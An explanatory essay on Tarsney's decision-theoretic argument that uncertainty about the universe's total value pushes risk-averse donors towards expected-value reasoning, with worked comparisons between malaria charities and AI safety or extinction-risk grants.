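# Does uncertainty about the rest of the universe strengthen the case for AI safety and extinction-risk work?

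## Why would a risk-averse donor hesitate over AI and extinction-risk work?

The argument from background uncertainty belongs to decision theory, the study of how to choose when results are uncertain. One person's good deeds add a very small amount to a very large total, all the value in the universe. Nobody knows how large that total is, or even whether the good in it outweighs the bad. According to the argument, this uncertainty removes much of a cautious person's reason to prefer a safe, modest good to a remote chance of an enormous one. The philosopher Tarsney worked out the underlying theory in *Exceeding Expectations* (2020). One of the choices he had in mind was between public health work in poor countries and work to reduce threats to the survival of civilisation.

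### A sure thing and a long shot

Suppose a donor could give $1 million to a charity that prevents deaths from malaria or vitamin A deficiency. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021), in figures updated in November 2025, estimates that saving a life costs between $3,500 and $5,500 on average across its four top charities. At those prices, $1 million would save about 180 to 285 people. At $5,000 a life, a round figure GiveWell uses in an illustration, it would save 200.

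She could instead fund work on AI safety, or on another threat such as nuclear war, and lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by a tiny amount p. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

The charity is a *sure thing* that is certain to do a modest amount of good, s, which here is 200. The grant is a *long shot* that has a small probability p of doing a vast amount of good, a, and otherwise does no good. Both amounts are in *life equivalents*, where one life equivalent is the value of saving one typical happy human life.

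Treating the charity's results as certain is a simplification. GiveWell says its estimates are often highly uncertain, and later donations may achieve less than the average. In GiveWell's illustration, the first $1 million of malaria nets saves 200 lives, but the next $2 million saves 250 because those nets go to places with less malaria. Still, the donor can be confident that giving to the charity will save a good number of people, and nearly as confident that giving to the long shot will save nobody.

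Many donors want to be confident that their giving does good. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* presents the Top Charities Fund as the option for donors who want both cost-effectiveness and a high level of confidence in their impact. GiveWell's autumn 2026 appeal, *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, now steers donors towards a more flexible fund that also pays for pilots and research, so even within global health, experts don't always recommend the most certain option. Safer giving can also do a lot of good. GiveWell (2026) directed $427 million in its 2025 year and expects 86,000 fewer deaths as a result of the grants for which reducing mortality was a main aim.

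### Expected value and risk aversion

The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. A 50 per cent chance of saving 500 lives has an expected value of 250, so a donor who maximises expected value prefers it to saving 200 for certain. The same donor prefers the long shot, which has a probability *p* of saving *a* lives, to the charity whenever *p* × *a* is greater than 200.

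Maximising expected value is not reckless, because it already counts possible disasters in full. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a standard case, due to Frank Jackson, in which a doctor can prescribe a drug that will mostly clear up a skin complaint, or gamble on one of two others, one of which would cure it completely while the other would kill the patient. If a partial cure is worth 90, a full cure 100 and death −100, the safe drug has an expected value of 90 and each gamble 0.

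A *risk-averse* donor prefers a safer option to a riskier one of equal or somewhat higher expected value. One way to model this is to score each outcome by the square root of the number of lives saved, then average the scores by probability. Saving 200 people for certain scores about 14.1, while a 50 per cent chance of saving 500 scores about 11.2, so the donor turns down the gamble. As Tarsney points out, a donor can care equally about every life at stake and always prefer saving more lives to saving fewer, however risk-averse she is.

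### Bostrom's calculation

Which option does better in expectation now depends on how large a is. If only the eight billion or so people alive today count, preventing extinction saves eight billion lives, and the long shot saves more lives in expectation once p is above one in 40 million. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future largely determine which of our options are best. For a longtermist, a is far larger, because extinction also prevents every later generation from existing.

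The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that a technologically mature civilisation descended from ours could support the equivalent of 10^52 human lives. He then supposed that this estimate had only a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10^50 lives in expectation. Reducing existential risk by the amount he considered, one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10^-20), would therefore be worth 10^30 lives in expectation.

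Bostrom wrote that the reduction in risk is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives, but his stated inputs give 10^30. Readers on a discussion forum spotted the mismatch in a thread called *help me understand this expected value calculation*. He understated his result by a factor of ten billion, but the numbers are so large that the error doesn't change his conclusion. If $1 million bought a reduction of 10^-20, the grant would be worth 5 × 10^27 times as much in expectation as the 200 lives saved by malaria nets. With Bostrom's inputs, p would have to fall below about 2 × 10^-48 before malaria nets came out ahead.

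Many people who are comfortable with expected value in ordinary cases balk here because of a problem usually called *fanaticism*. In *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, Baker (2024) defines a decision theory as fanatical, roughly, when it requires low-probability possibilities to dominate our decisions. If a hundred billion billion donors each took an independent chance of 10^-20, on average one of them would succeed. The donor gives up saving 200 people and is practically certain to get nothing in return. There is also no natural stopping point, because a large enough imagined payoff can make up for any probability, however small. In the extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and promises (or threatens) something so enormous that it outweighs even your near-total disbelief.

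As Tarsney describes it, the common intuition is that taking a long shot at doing an astronomical amount of good isn't irrational but is optional, so a person may reasonably choose a high probability of doing a lot of good instead.

Mild caution is not enough to make the donor choose the charity, though. Under the square-root scoring, 10^52 lives score 10^26, and even after multiplying by 1 per cent and by 10^-20, the long shot scores 10,000 against 14 for the charity. To prefer the charity on Bostrom's numbers, she needs a score that grows far more slowly, something like the number of digits in the number of lives saved. Then 10^52 lives score 53 and 200 lives score 3, and multiplying 53 by a chance of one in 10^22 leaves the long shot far below the charity.

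### The danger from AI and the effect of one grant

A donor can hesitate like this and still think AI extremely dangerous. People often confuse the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe with the probability that a particular grant prevents it. In the example, p is the second probability.

A donor's chance of preventing an existential catastrophe can be far smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing one, and that $10 billion of well-chosen work would lower that to 9 per cent. If every dollar contributed equally, $1 million would lower the risk by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. The donor would then have a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference, which is a hundred thousand times smaller than the chance of catastrophe. Otherwise, the donation would not change the outcome, because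 the catastrophe would not have happened anyway, would happen despite the donation, or would have been prevented by other people's work.

The probability p that a grant prevents a catastrophe cannot be higher than the probability that the catastrophe would happen without the grant. But if nobody knows how to make AI safer, p is close to zero even if a catastrophe is likely. This donor therefore needs evidence that the grant could make AI safer, as well as evidence that AI is dangerous.

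One in a million is fourteen orders of magnitude larger than Bostrom's 10^-20, and it is much less obvious that acting on such a chance is fanatical. Funders accept long odds even in ordinary work. A fundraising letter published by Zvi (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, includes an estimate by Dylan Matthews of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving about the Jones Act, an American law that confines domestic shipping to a small fleet of qualifying vessels. By his organisation's usual standard, he estimates, it would be worth spending $1.7 million for a 1 per cent chance of repealing the Act ten years early. Few people would call that a Pascalian wager. A hesitant donor would want to know where, between 1 per cent and 10^-20, the charge of fanaticism becomes persuasive.

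### Is the hesitation a mistake?

A risk-averse donor's hesitation would be irrational if rationality required everyone to maximise expected value. Tarsney thinks neither of the two standard arguments for that requirement settles what attitude to take to risks with lives.

One argument for maximising expected value depends on an endless series of independent gambles, over which this policy is practically certain to do better than any rival. Nobody faces an endless series. A few hundred rounds may be enough for coin tosses, but a donor who made one grant a year, each with a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, would wait a million years, on average, for her first success.

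The other argument is based on consistency. Mathematicians and economists have proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain coherence conditions behaves as if she were maximising the expectation of *some* measure of utility. But the theorems don't specify the measure, which could be the number of lives saved, its square root, or the number of digits in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry likewise notes that an outcome with twice the total welfare need not have twice the utility.

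Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, agrees that the usual arguments fail to favour maximising expected value over risk-averse alternatives. His new argument is that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value throughout if they looked at their choices as one long series. This seems persuasive for moderate gambles, but it is harder to see how it helps with extreme long shots, where even a lifetime of choices will most likely end without a single success.

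So far, then, the donor's hesitation is rationally permissible. But if rationality requires only coherence, it also permits attitudes that are hard to defend. A person could prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 people to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000, or even a 1 per cent chance of saving 1,001 people to saving 1,000 for certain. Tarsney, who gives both examples, takes them as evidence that the theory is missing something. He wants a principle that rules out such choices without requiring anyone to pursue an outcome with a probability of 10^-20.

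### The argument in four premises

Tarsney tries to derive that principle from the agent's uncertainty about everything her choice does not affect. Here is the argument applied to the donor with $1 million.

1. The agent is impartial: she cares about how much value the world contains, whoever enjoys it and whoever brings it about.
2. *Background value*, meaning all the value in the universe that does not depend on her present choice, is vast, and she is very uncertain how much of it there is.
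3. Uncertainty of this kind makes cautious agents act much like agents who maximise expected value.
4. Expected value favours AI and extinction-risk work over proven near-term charity.

*Conclusion:* cautious, impartial agents should favour AI and extinction-risk work too.

Premise 1 excludes more people than it might seem to. A donor may care most that *her* money helps somebody, in which case what happens in distant galaxies is irrelevant to her. *Layman's Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* warns that the argument may not apply to someone who is trying to maximise the difference she makes herself. How many donors think this way, and whether their attitude is defensible, are part of the question of which kinds of caution are compatible with the argument.

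The idea behind premise 2 is familiar from personal finance. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019), an earlier version of the same paper, describes a young woman choosing a fund for her retirement account. She cares about her total wealth at 65, which is the value of her shares in the fund plus everything else she will own, and she is uncertain about both. The basic argument assumes that the value of everything else is statistically independent of which option she picks and how well it does. That is doubtful for retirement savings, because a crash can hit the fund and her other assets together. It may also be doubtful for the universe, depending on whether humanity's prospects are linked to those of life elsewhere.

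Premise 4 does not depend on attitudes to risk, and someone could reject it while accepting everything else. The work might backfire, or it might save a future that contains more misery than happiness, in which case a is negative. The future might be much smaller than Bostrom supposed. There may also be better ways to help future generations. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that many interventions can substantially shape the long-term future without reducing existential risk. The premise therefore raises two questions: what follows if the work backfires or the future it saves is bad, and whether expected value favours such work in the first place.

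The remaining premise, premise 3, is the new part of the argument and the least intuitive. It relies on *stochastic dominance*, a relation between options that gives even very cautious people a reason to prefer one of them. The first question is how stochastic dominance could turn uncertainty about the rest of the universe into a reason to follow expected value. The word "much" in the premise also matters, because Tarsney designed his theory to let people turn down gambles with sufficiently small chances of success. A donor who accepts the whole theory may still be free to refuse a 10^-20 chance. Whether she is equally free to refuse a one-in-a-million chance depends on how likely success must be before a long shot beats a sure good.

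## Why does uncertainty about the rest of the universe push cautious agents toward expected value?

The malaria charity appeals to a cautious donor because it guarantees that 200 people live. But an impartial donor cares about how much value the whole world contains, and that total could be enormous or dreadful whichever option she picks. Tarsney argues that when she compares options by the totals they could lead to, the riskier option often gives her a better chance of reaching every level of value, including the very low levels that worry cautious people most.

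### Stochastic dominance

One option *stochastically dominates* another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance of reaching at least one level. Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin toss. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails. Both have a 50 per cent chance of paying at least $1, but only the Tails ticket can pay $2, so it dominates even though it pays nothing on heads.

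A third ticket that pays $2 on heads shows why nobody should choose the Heads ticket. It offers the same chances of the same payoffs as the Tails ticket, so someone who cares only about the money should value the two equally. It is also better than the Heads ticket, since it pays a dollar more on heads and the same on tails. The same argument works for any dominated option, if the possibilities are divided finely enough into equally likely cases.

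Almost every theory of rational choice therefore rules out choosing a dominated option. Someone who maximises expected utility will always rank a dominating option higher, as long as her utility rises with the number of lives saved. The same is true under the best-known rivals to expected utility, which allow further kinds of risk aversion. Even prospect theory, a psychological model of how people actually choose, was revised largely because its original version allowed people to pick dominated options, which the later version rules out. The remaining disputes concern special cases, such as gambles with no finite expected value and outcomes that nobody can compare.

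Tarsney goes much further, proposing that avoiding dominated options is the *only* requirement on choices under uncertainty, so that any undominated option is permissible. He calls this view "radically revisionary". A donor who rejects it must still answer his argument, which needs only the uncontroversial claim that choosing a dominated option is impermissible.

The uncontroversial half looks too weak to help here. Saving 200 people for certain gives a better chance than the long shot of saving at least 200, but a worse chance of saving at least a billion. Neither option dominates the other, so dominance alone doesn't rule out either choice for a donor.

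### How a background changes the comparison

Tarsney's simplest example is the Basic Gamble, which has a 50 per cent chance of saving two lives and a 50 per cent chance of causing one death. The alternative is to do nothing. He sets aside any special duty not to kill, so only the number of lives matters. On average the gamble saves half a life. Considered alone, neither option dominates the other, because the gamble could save two lives but could also cause a death.

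The total value also depends on everything else in the world, and the agent doesn't know how much that background is worth. For any level x, saving two lives lifts the total to x only if the background falls short of x by two units or less. Causing a death drops the total below x only if the background reaches x with less than one unit to spare. The good and bad results are equally likely, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching x if the background is more likely to land in the two-unit range just below x than in the one-unit range just above it.

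Because the lower strip is twice as wide, the gamble improves her chance of reaching x unless the background's probability density (its probability per unit of value) is about twice as high in the upper strip as in the lower. If the density never changes by more than a factor of two across three units, this exception cannot occur at any x, so the gamble dominates.

Tarsney uses a *Laplace distribution* as an example of a background. Its density has a sharp central peak and falls off exponentially on both sides, so that each further step of a given length divides it by the same factor. He centres it on zero and gives it a 95 per cent interval from −500 to +500 lives. Across three units, its density changes by less than 2 per cent. These are the agent's chances of reaching three different totals:

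| Total value of the world | Chance if she does nothing | Chance if she gambles |
|---|---|---|
| At least −500 | 97.500% | 97.507% |
| At least 0 | 50.000% | 50.148% |
| At least +500 | 2.500% | 2.508% |

The improvements are tiny because the gamble involves only two or three lives, but they occur at every level. Someone should therefore gamble whether they care only about avoiding very bad worlds or only about reaching very good ones. Even a fairly narrow background is enough for the Basic Gamble to dominate. With a Laplace distribution, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half) needs to be only about three lives.

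This effect depends on the agent being uncertain about how much value the rest of the world contains, not just on that amount being large. If she knew that it was exactly a trillion units, the gamble would leave the total either two units above a trillion or one unit below. She could then be as cautious about falling below a trillion as she had been about falling below zero. When she has no idea what the total is, she can't tell whether her choice will move it past the level she cares about.

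### The Sufficiency Theorem

Tarsney generalises the example in what he calls the Sufficiency Theorem. Take two options, O₁ and O₂, and for each amount of good x let

Δ(x) = Pr(O₁ yields at least x) − Pr(O₂ yields at least x).

Here the background is left out. Plotted against x, Δ lies above zero wherever O₁ has the better chance and below zero wherever O₂ does. Call the area above zero the upside, U, and the area below zero the downside, D. The difference U − D is exactly the amount by which O₁'s expected value exceeds O₂'s. Finally, let R be the largest factor by which the background density β changes between any two points no further apart than the best and worst payoffs at stake. The theorem is:

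if U / D > R, then O₁ stochastically dominates O₂ once the background is added.

The proof extends the reasoning about strips. At any level of total value, O₁'s advantages add at least U times the lowest background density in the relevant stretch, and its disadvantages subtract at most D times the highest. The net change is therefore positive if U/D is greater than the ratio of the highest density to the lowest. In the Basic Gamble, the upside is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the downside is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the density must vary by less than a factor of two over a range of three units, as before.

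Stretching the background flattens it, which brings R closer to 1. An option with even a slightly higher expected value than another will therefore dominate it if the background is wide enough. No independent background can make an option dominate one with a higher expected value. So the wider the background, the closer the ranking by dominance comes to the ranking by expected value.

The theorem applies to the donor who turned down a 50 per cent chance of saving 500 people in favour of saving 200 for certain. Compared with the sure option, the gamble has an expected upside of 150 lives and an expected downside of 100, so it dominates whenever R is below 1.5. With a Laplace background, an interquartile range of about 1,700 lives is enough to meet that condition. Tarsney thinks the actual range must be at least on the order of a billion lives.

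Tarsney varies the Basic Gamble to show how little room is left for caution. The new version still has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death, but it saves two lives with probability p and otherwise has no effect. Its expected value is positive when p is above 0.25. With the Laplace background running from −500 to +500, the gamble dominates doing nothing once p is above about 0.25226. So even the most cautious agent can reject the gamble despite its positive expected value only when p is between 0.25 and about 0.25226.

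The result doesn't depend much on the shape of the background. Tarsney repeats the calculation with a *Cauchy distribution*, which has much fatter tails, and with the same 95 per cent interval the threshold is about 0.25969. It is slightly higher because this Cauchy curve concentrates more probability in the middle and falls away faster there. As a rule of thumb, when the background's interquartile range is ten times the range of payoffs, an option dominates if its upside exceeds its downside by about 15 per cent with a Laplace background, or 22 per cent with a Cauchy one. For small chances of vast payoffs, the expected value may have to be far more favourable than this before the option dominates.

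Tarsney and the economists Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz each found this effect, and each side describes the other's work as independent. Tarsney's curriculum vitae (2025) lists talks in York and Lyon in June 2018 on whether stochastic dominance can constrain attitudes to risk. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) posted their version, *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, that July, and the *Journal of Political Economy* published it in 2020. They had in mind people whose wages or house prices might fall for reasons unrelated to the gamble they face, and they showed that such background risk can be strong enough to turn a ranking by expected value into a ranking by dominance. Two separate derivations are good evidence that the mathematics is sound, but they aren't evidence about whether the total value of the universe behaves like the right kind of background risk.

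The theorem and the test case come from Tarsney's 2020 working paper, subtitled *Stochastic Dominance as a General Decision Theory*. By March 2023 he was presenting work called *Expected Value, to a Point: Moral Decision-Making under Background Uncertainty*, and his August 2025 curriculum vitae listed an article of that name as forthcoming in the philosophy journal *Noûs*. The new title refers to moral decision-making and omits any mention of a general decision theory, but this is only weak evidence that he no longer defends stochastic dominance as a general theory of rational choice.

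### What the theorem assumes

One assumption is that the value of the world equals the value of what the agent's choice produces plus the value of everything else. Classical utilitarians already accept this because they sum welfare. Tarsney argues that people with more mixed moral views can usually accept it too. For example, someone who also cares about keeping promises can count a kept promise as part of what her choice produces. The assumption would fail for someone who thinks an extra happy life matters less the more happy lives there already are.

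The theorem also requires the background to be independent of the choice and its results, an assumption that can be challenged for work on extinction risk.

The remaining condition is that the background's tails must be no thinner than exponential. (Strictly, there must be a limit to how steeply the density can fall in proportion to its height.) A bell curve fails this test because its density falls by a larger factor with each step away from the centre. Suppose the agent's background were a bell curve with the same 95 per cent interval of −500 to +500. The Basic Gamble would then improve her chance of doing at least as well as any given level down to about −31,300 lives, some 120 standard deviations below the centre, and slightly worsen it for levels below that. The gamble would therefore no longer dominate, though only an agent preoccupied with worlds that have practically no chance of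 existing could refuse it for this reason.

Tarsney gives three arguments that our uncertainty about the universe has fat enough tails. He points out that with thin tails, a person would have to be far more confident in one hypothesis than in another almost identical to it, though nobody has evidence that could separate the two. For instance, she would have to think a total 18,946,867,974,834 units below zero far more likely than a total one unit lower, and her relative confidence would have to keep growing as the totals got further from zero.

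A more concrete argument comes from cosmology. If space has the simplest shape, it is finite only if it curves slightly, and the less it curves, the bigger it is. Measurements put the curvature close to zero and can't exclude values closer still, so they set no upper limit on size. Tarsney follows the cosmologists Vardanyan and colleagues in starting from the assumption that all degrees of curvature within a certain range are equally likely. The probability density of a universe of volume V then falls in proportion to V^(−5/3). Doubling the volume divides the density by about 3.2 however large the universe already is, whereas with an exponential tail, each doubling would divide it by a larger factor than the last. If the number of beings rises with the volume, and their average welfare might be either positive or negative, their total welfare has fat tails in both directions.

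His last argument is the simplest and probably the hardest to resist. Someone who is unsure which distribution is right should average the candidates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is. Far enough out, nearly all of that average comes from the candidate with the fattest tails. So someone who is almost sure of a bell curve, but gives a one-in-a-trillion chance to a distribution with exponential tails, ends up with exponential tails. If the background is also wide, the change from one curve to the other is gradual enough to cause no problems.

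Very fat tails raise a problem for expected value itself. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution for the value of humanity's future that resembles a Cauchy distribution, which has no expected value. An agent who tried to maximise the expected total value of the world then couldn't rank any options, because the expected total would be undefined for each of them. Dominance avoids this problem. In one of Tarsney's illustrations of the Basic Gamble, the background is a Cauchy distribution and the gamble still dominates.

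Tarsney acknowledges that an infinite universe is harder to deal with. If the universe contains infinitely many beings, simple addition no longer gives a usable total, and philosophers haven't agreed on what should replace it. He assumes there is some sensible way to compare infinite worlds, and notes that they are at least as big a problem for expected-value reasoning as for his own argument.

### Methuselah's box

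The conclusion still sounds strange, because it makes what a donor ought to do on Earth depend on her uncertainty about beings in distant galaxies whom she can never affect.

Tarsney answers with a two-part story. In *Methuselah's Choice*, Methuselah is the only sentient being who will ever exist, and he has so far felt neither good nor bad. He will make only one decision in his life, between 100 years of happy life for certain and a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 happy years, with none otherwise. The gamble is worth 150 years in expectation, but Tarsney thinks Methuselah may reasonably choose either. Arguments like Zhao's, which rely on averages over many choices, don't help Methuselah because he makes only one.

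*Methuselah's Box* adds a magic box. After he chooses, the box draws a random number from a Laplace distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 10,000 years, which gives an interquartile range of nearly 14,000. He receives that many extra happy years if the number is positive, or that many unhappy years if it is negative, and unhappy years cancel happy ones one for one. If he takes the safe option and the box gives −2,000, he will live 1,900 unhappy years.

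The safe option no longer guarantees Methuselah 100 happy years, which was its appeal. It now gives him a 50 per cent chance of ending up with at least 100, while the gamble gives him about 50.2 per cent. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching any other total, so it dominates, and Tarsney concludes that he ought to take it. If the box's scale were below about 1,600 years, the gamble would no longer dominate and he could reasonably choose the safe option.

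Tarsney then introduces Alice, a utilitarian who can do 100 happy life-years of good for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of doing 1,500. Her uncertainty about the rest of the universe has the same shape and width as the uncertainty about the output of Methuselah's box. The years belong to other people, but that makes no difference to a utilitarian, so if Methuselah should take the riskier option because of the box, Alice should take it because of her uncertainty about the universe.

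The analogy works for Alice because she cares only about the total. Methuselah loses his guarantee because he has to live through whatever the box produces, but the people Alice could help will still have their 100 extra years, whatever is happening in other galaxies. This difference matters to many donors, because a donor who wants to be sure that she herself did some good still has that assurance, and the story gives her no reason to give it up.

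The argument also applies to people who don't care about the whole universe. Someone who cares only about her own village is still uncertain how well it will do for reasons unrelated to her choice, and Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is usually large compared with the stakes of an ordinary decision. Her uncertainty is much smaller than Alice's, though, so it constrains her less.

### The same effect in two theories of risk aversion

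Dominance determines what all cautious agents must do, whatever form their caution takes. Examining particular kinds of caution shows why they all lead to roughly the same choices.

Start with the donor who scores outcomes by a smooth curve u that gets flatter as value increases, such as the square root. Let B be the background and X the payoff of her choice. If X is small compared with the distance over which the curve bends, then

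E[u(B + X)] ≈ E[u(B)] + E[u′(B)] × E[X],

where E stands for the average over all possibilities and u′ for the slope of the curve. The background and the payoff are independent, which is why their averages can be multiplied. The term E[u(B)] is the same for every option, and so is the average slope E[u′(B)]. All that differs is E[X], the expected payoff, and so she ranks small gambles by their expected value. The correction for risk depends on the square of the payoff and on how sharply the curve bends, and for small payoffs it is negligible.

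The square-root donor preferred saving 200 lives for certain to a 50 per cent chance of saving 500 when she scored only the lives she saved. Suppose she instead scores the total value of the world, and everything else in it is worth a billion lives. Saving 200 for certain now raises her score by about 0.0032, while the gamble raises it by about 0.0040 on average, so she now prefers the gamble. The ratio of these gains is 200 to 250, the same as the ratio of expected lives saved. She is as averse to risk as before, but her curve is practically straight over a few hundred lives in a billion.

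Some cautious agents use an exponential curve, u(v) = −e^(−αv), where a larger α means more caution. An independent background multiplies the score of every option by the same factor, so it cannot change how these agents rank their options. This is consistent with the theorem because of its condition on the background's tails. If the background has exponential tails and α is too large, the average score is minus infinity for every option, so the agent can't use it to compare them. The agents who can still compare options are only mildly cautious over the width of the background, and they already value small gambles at almost their expected value. If the background is a bell curve, the scores stay finite however large α is, and an extremely cautious agent can go on refusing the Basic Gamble.

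The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a different account of caution, called *risk-weighted expected utility*. Her agents can be cautious even if they value each extra life equally, because they give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst case. An agent starts from the value of the worst possible outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p) rather than by its probability p. For example, a cautious agent with r(p) = p² values a 50 per cent chance of saving 500 people at 0.25 × 500 = 125, and so prefers to save 200 for certain.

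Now give her an uncertain background with density β. Write q(t) for the chance that the total reaches t without her help. A small independent payoff with expected value m raises that chance by about m × β(t). In her calculation, a small increase in a probability q counts r′(q) times, where r′ is the slope of r. Adding up the gains at every level gives

m × ∫ r′(q(t)) β(t) dt = m × ∫₀¹ r′(q) dq = m × (r(1) − r(0)) = m.

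The middle step holds because q(t) falls from 1 to 0 as t rises, at the rate β(t). The last step holds because every such function r gives certainty a weight of 1 and impossibility a weight of 0.

If r(p) = p², then r′(q) = 2q, so she gives nearly double weight to improvements in totals that the world was almost sure to reach, and almost none to improvements in totals it had little chance of reaching. A payoff that is independent of the background adds the same expected amount whether the rest of the world is going well or badly, so the extra weight and the missing weight cancel. With a Laplace background whose interquartile range is a billion lives, she values the 50 per cent chance of saving 500 lives at about 0.00002 of a life less than 250, compared with 125 without the background. If the payoff came mainly when the rest of the world was already going well, the weights would not cancel.

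### Who needed the argument?

Both derivations apply to payoffs that are small compared with the background, so they don't cover a small chance of 10^52 lives. Many cautious donors would already accept that gamble without these arguments because the payoff is so large.

Suppose a grant has a one-in-a-billion chance of enabling 10^52 lives and cannot do any harm. Buchak's agent with r(p) = p² treats the chance as 10^-18, a billion times smaller than it is. Even with no background, she still values the grant at 10^34 lives, compared with 200 for the charity. Cubing the probability would give 10^25 lives, and raising it to the fifth power would give 10 million. On these figures, ordinary versions of risk-weighted theory, which Baker discusses in his study of fanaticism, don't seem to stop enormous payoffs from outweighing tiny probabilities. The square-root donor also chose the long shot on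 Bostrom's numbers.

The argument changes the choice for people whose caution is much stronger than that, like the donor who scores an outcome by its base-10 logarithm, which is roughly the number of digits in it. If she counts only the lives she saves, the charity scores 2.3 and the long shot averages 52 billionths, so she chooses the charity. Suppose instead that she scores the world's total, and the rest of the world is worth a trillion lives. Saving 200 people now adds less than a ten-billionth to her score, while the long shot adds 40 billionths on average, over 400 times as much, so she switches. But if the rest of the world is worth only a billion lives, the charity adds about 87 billionths and the long shot 43, so she stays with the charity.

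## How likely must success be before a long shot beats a sure good?

The donor who scores outcomes by their logarithm switches from the charity to the long shot once the rest of the world is worth enough. A donor with a different kind of caution would switch at a different point. Tarsney looks for the chance of success above which the long shot stochastically dominates the sure good, so that no kind of caution can justify refusing it.

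### The Necessity Theorem

The Sufficiency Theorem picks out cases where one option must dominate another. Its companion, the Necessity Theorem, picks out cases where domination is impossible. As before, Δ(x) is the difference between the two options' chances of yielding at least x, leaving out the background, and β is the background's probability density. Write Δ⁻(x) for the size of O₁'s shortfall at x, which is zero wherever O₁ has the better chance. At a total value of t, these shortfalls cost O₁ a certain amount of probability:

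loss(t) = ∫ Δ⁻(t − y) β(y) dy.

The theorem is:

O₁ can dominate O₂ only if the largest value of Δ is greater than the largest loss.

O₁'s gain at any total is an average of its advantages, weighted by how likely each background value is, so it can't exceed the largest of those advantages. If the loss at some total is greater than that largest advantage, O₁ is less likely than the other option to reach that total and therefore doesn't dominate.

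Now let O₁ be the long shot and O₂ the charity. For payoffs up to s, the charity is ahead by 1 − p, since it is certain to deliver them. For payoffs between s and a, the long shot is ahead by p. The largest value of Δ is therefore p. The loss at t is 1 − p multiplied by the chance that the background falls short of t by s or less. If M is the highest probability that the background gives to any stretch of width s, the long shot can dominate only if

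p > (1 − p) × M, or equivalently p > M / (1 + M).

When M is small, this means that p must be greater than about M. The size of the prize, a, has dropped out.

M is roughly s times the background's peak density, which is about 0.69 divided by the interquartile range (IQR) for a Laplace distribution and about 0.64 divided by the IQR for a Cauchy distribution. Tarsney's rule of thumb is that a long shot with no downside begins to dominate when p reaches about s/IQR. If the sure thing is worth 10 lives and the IQR is a billion lives, the threshold is about 10^-8. The rule is accurate to within a factor of about two, as long as the background has no sharp spike.

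### Why a bigger prize stops helping

For any level of total value t, the choice matters only in cases where the background alone falls below t. The charity lifts the total to t if the shortfall is s or less. A vast prize would make up practically any shortfall, but it arrives only with probability p. So the long shot gives the better chance of reaching t when p is greater than the share of these cases in which the shortfall is s or less. Once the prize is big enough to make up almost any shortfall, making it bigger barely improves that chance.

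With a Laplace background of scale ρ, that share is 1 − e^(−s/ρ) at every level below the centre, and smaller above it. The exact condition for a vast prize to dominate is therefore

p ≥ 1 − e^(−s/ρ), where IQR = 2ρ ln 2.

For small s, this is about s/ρ, or 1.39 × s/IQR. For a Cauchy background, it is about 1.45 × s/IQR. The difference hardly matters here, because the estimates of p and the IQR are uncertain by many powers of ten.

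The same reasoning gives the condition for a prize of any size:

p ≥ (1 − e^(−s/ρ)) / (1 − e^(−a/ρ)).

If both payoffs are small compared with ρ, the right-hand side is close to s/a, and the long shot dominates almost as soon as it has the higher expected value. If the prize is much larger than ρ, the denominator is close to 1, and the prize counts as if it were worth only ρ. In one of Tarsney's examples, ρ is 1,000 and the long shot is a 1 per cent chance of an infinitely good result. That chance dominates any sure good up to slightly more than 10, which is 1 per cent of ρ.

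Tarsney also builds a "Pascalian" version of the Basic Gamble. It still has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death, but with probability p it saves 2,000 lives instead of two. With the Laplace background that runs from −500 to +500, it has a positive expected value once p is above 0.00025, but it dominates doing nothing only once p is above about 0.0030. Here are the results for other prizes, using the same background:

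| Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance at which expected value breaks even | Chance needed to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.0266 |
| 200 | 0.0025 | 0.0043 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |
| 2,000,000 | 0.00000025 | 0.0030 |

The interquartile range here is about 231 lives. For prizes well below that, dominance and expected value require nearly the same chance of success. Above it, dominance requires a higher chance, and in the last row it requires 12,000 times the break-even chance. A Cauchy background with the same 95 per cent interval gives a somewhat stricter threshold, about 0.0095 for the 2,000-life gamble.

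Bostrom's figure of 10^52 lives therefore helps the longtermist less than it seems. Suppose a grant has a 10^-10 chance of success and the charity would save 200 people. If the prize is 10^52 lives, the grant dominates when the background has an IQR of about 2.8 × 10^12. Cutting the prize by a factor of 10^39, to ten trillion lives, widens the necessary IQR by less than 1 per cent, so a sceptic who makes that cut barely weakens this part of the argument.

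### Free to decline

Below the threshold, neither option dominates, so on Tarsney's theory the donor may give to the charity or choose the grant for its expected value. *Layman’s Summary of Resolving Pascallian Decision Problems with Stochastic Dominance* describes the gamble as better "across the board" than the guarantee, but this is true only above the threshold.

If background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution, a donor who refuses a grant whose chance of success is just below the threshold must be worried mainly about the lower half of the range of possible totals, where the charity has a slight advantage. A donor who cares most about reaching an excellent total that the world has only a 10 per cent chance of reaching would favour the grant even if its chance of success were about a ninth of the threshold.

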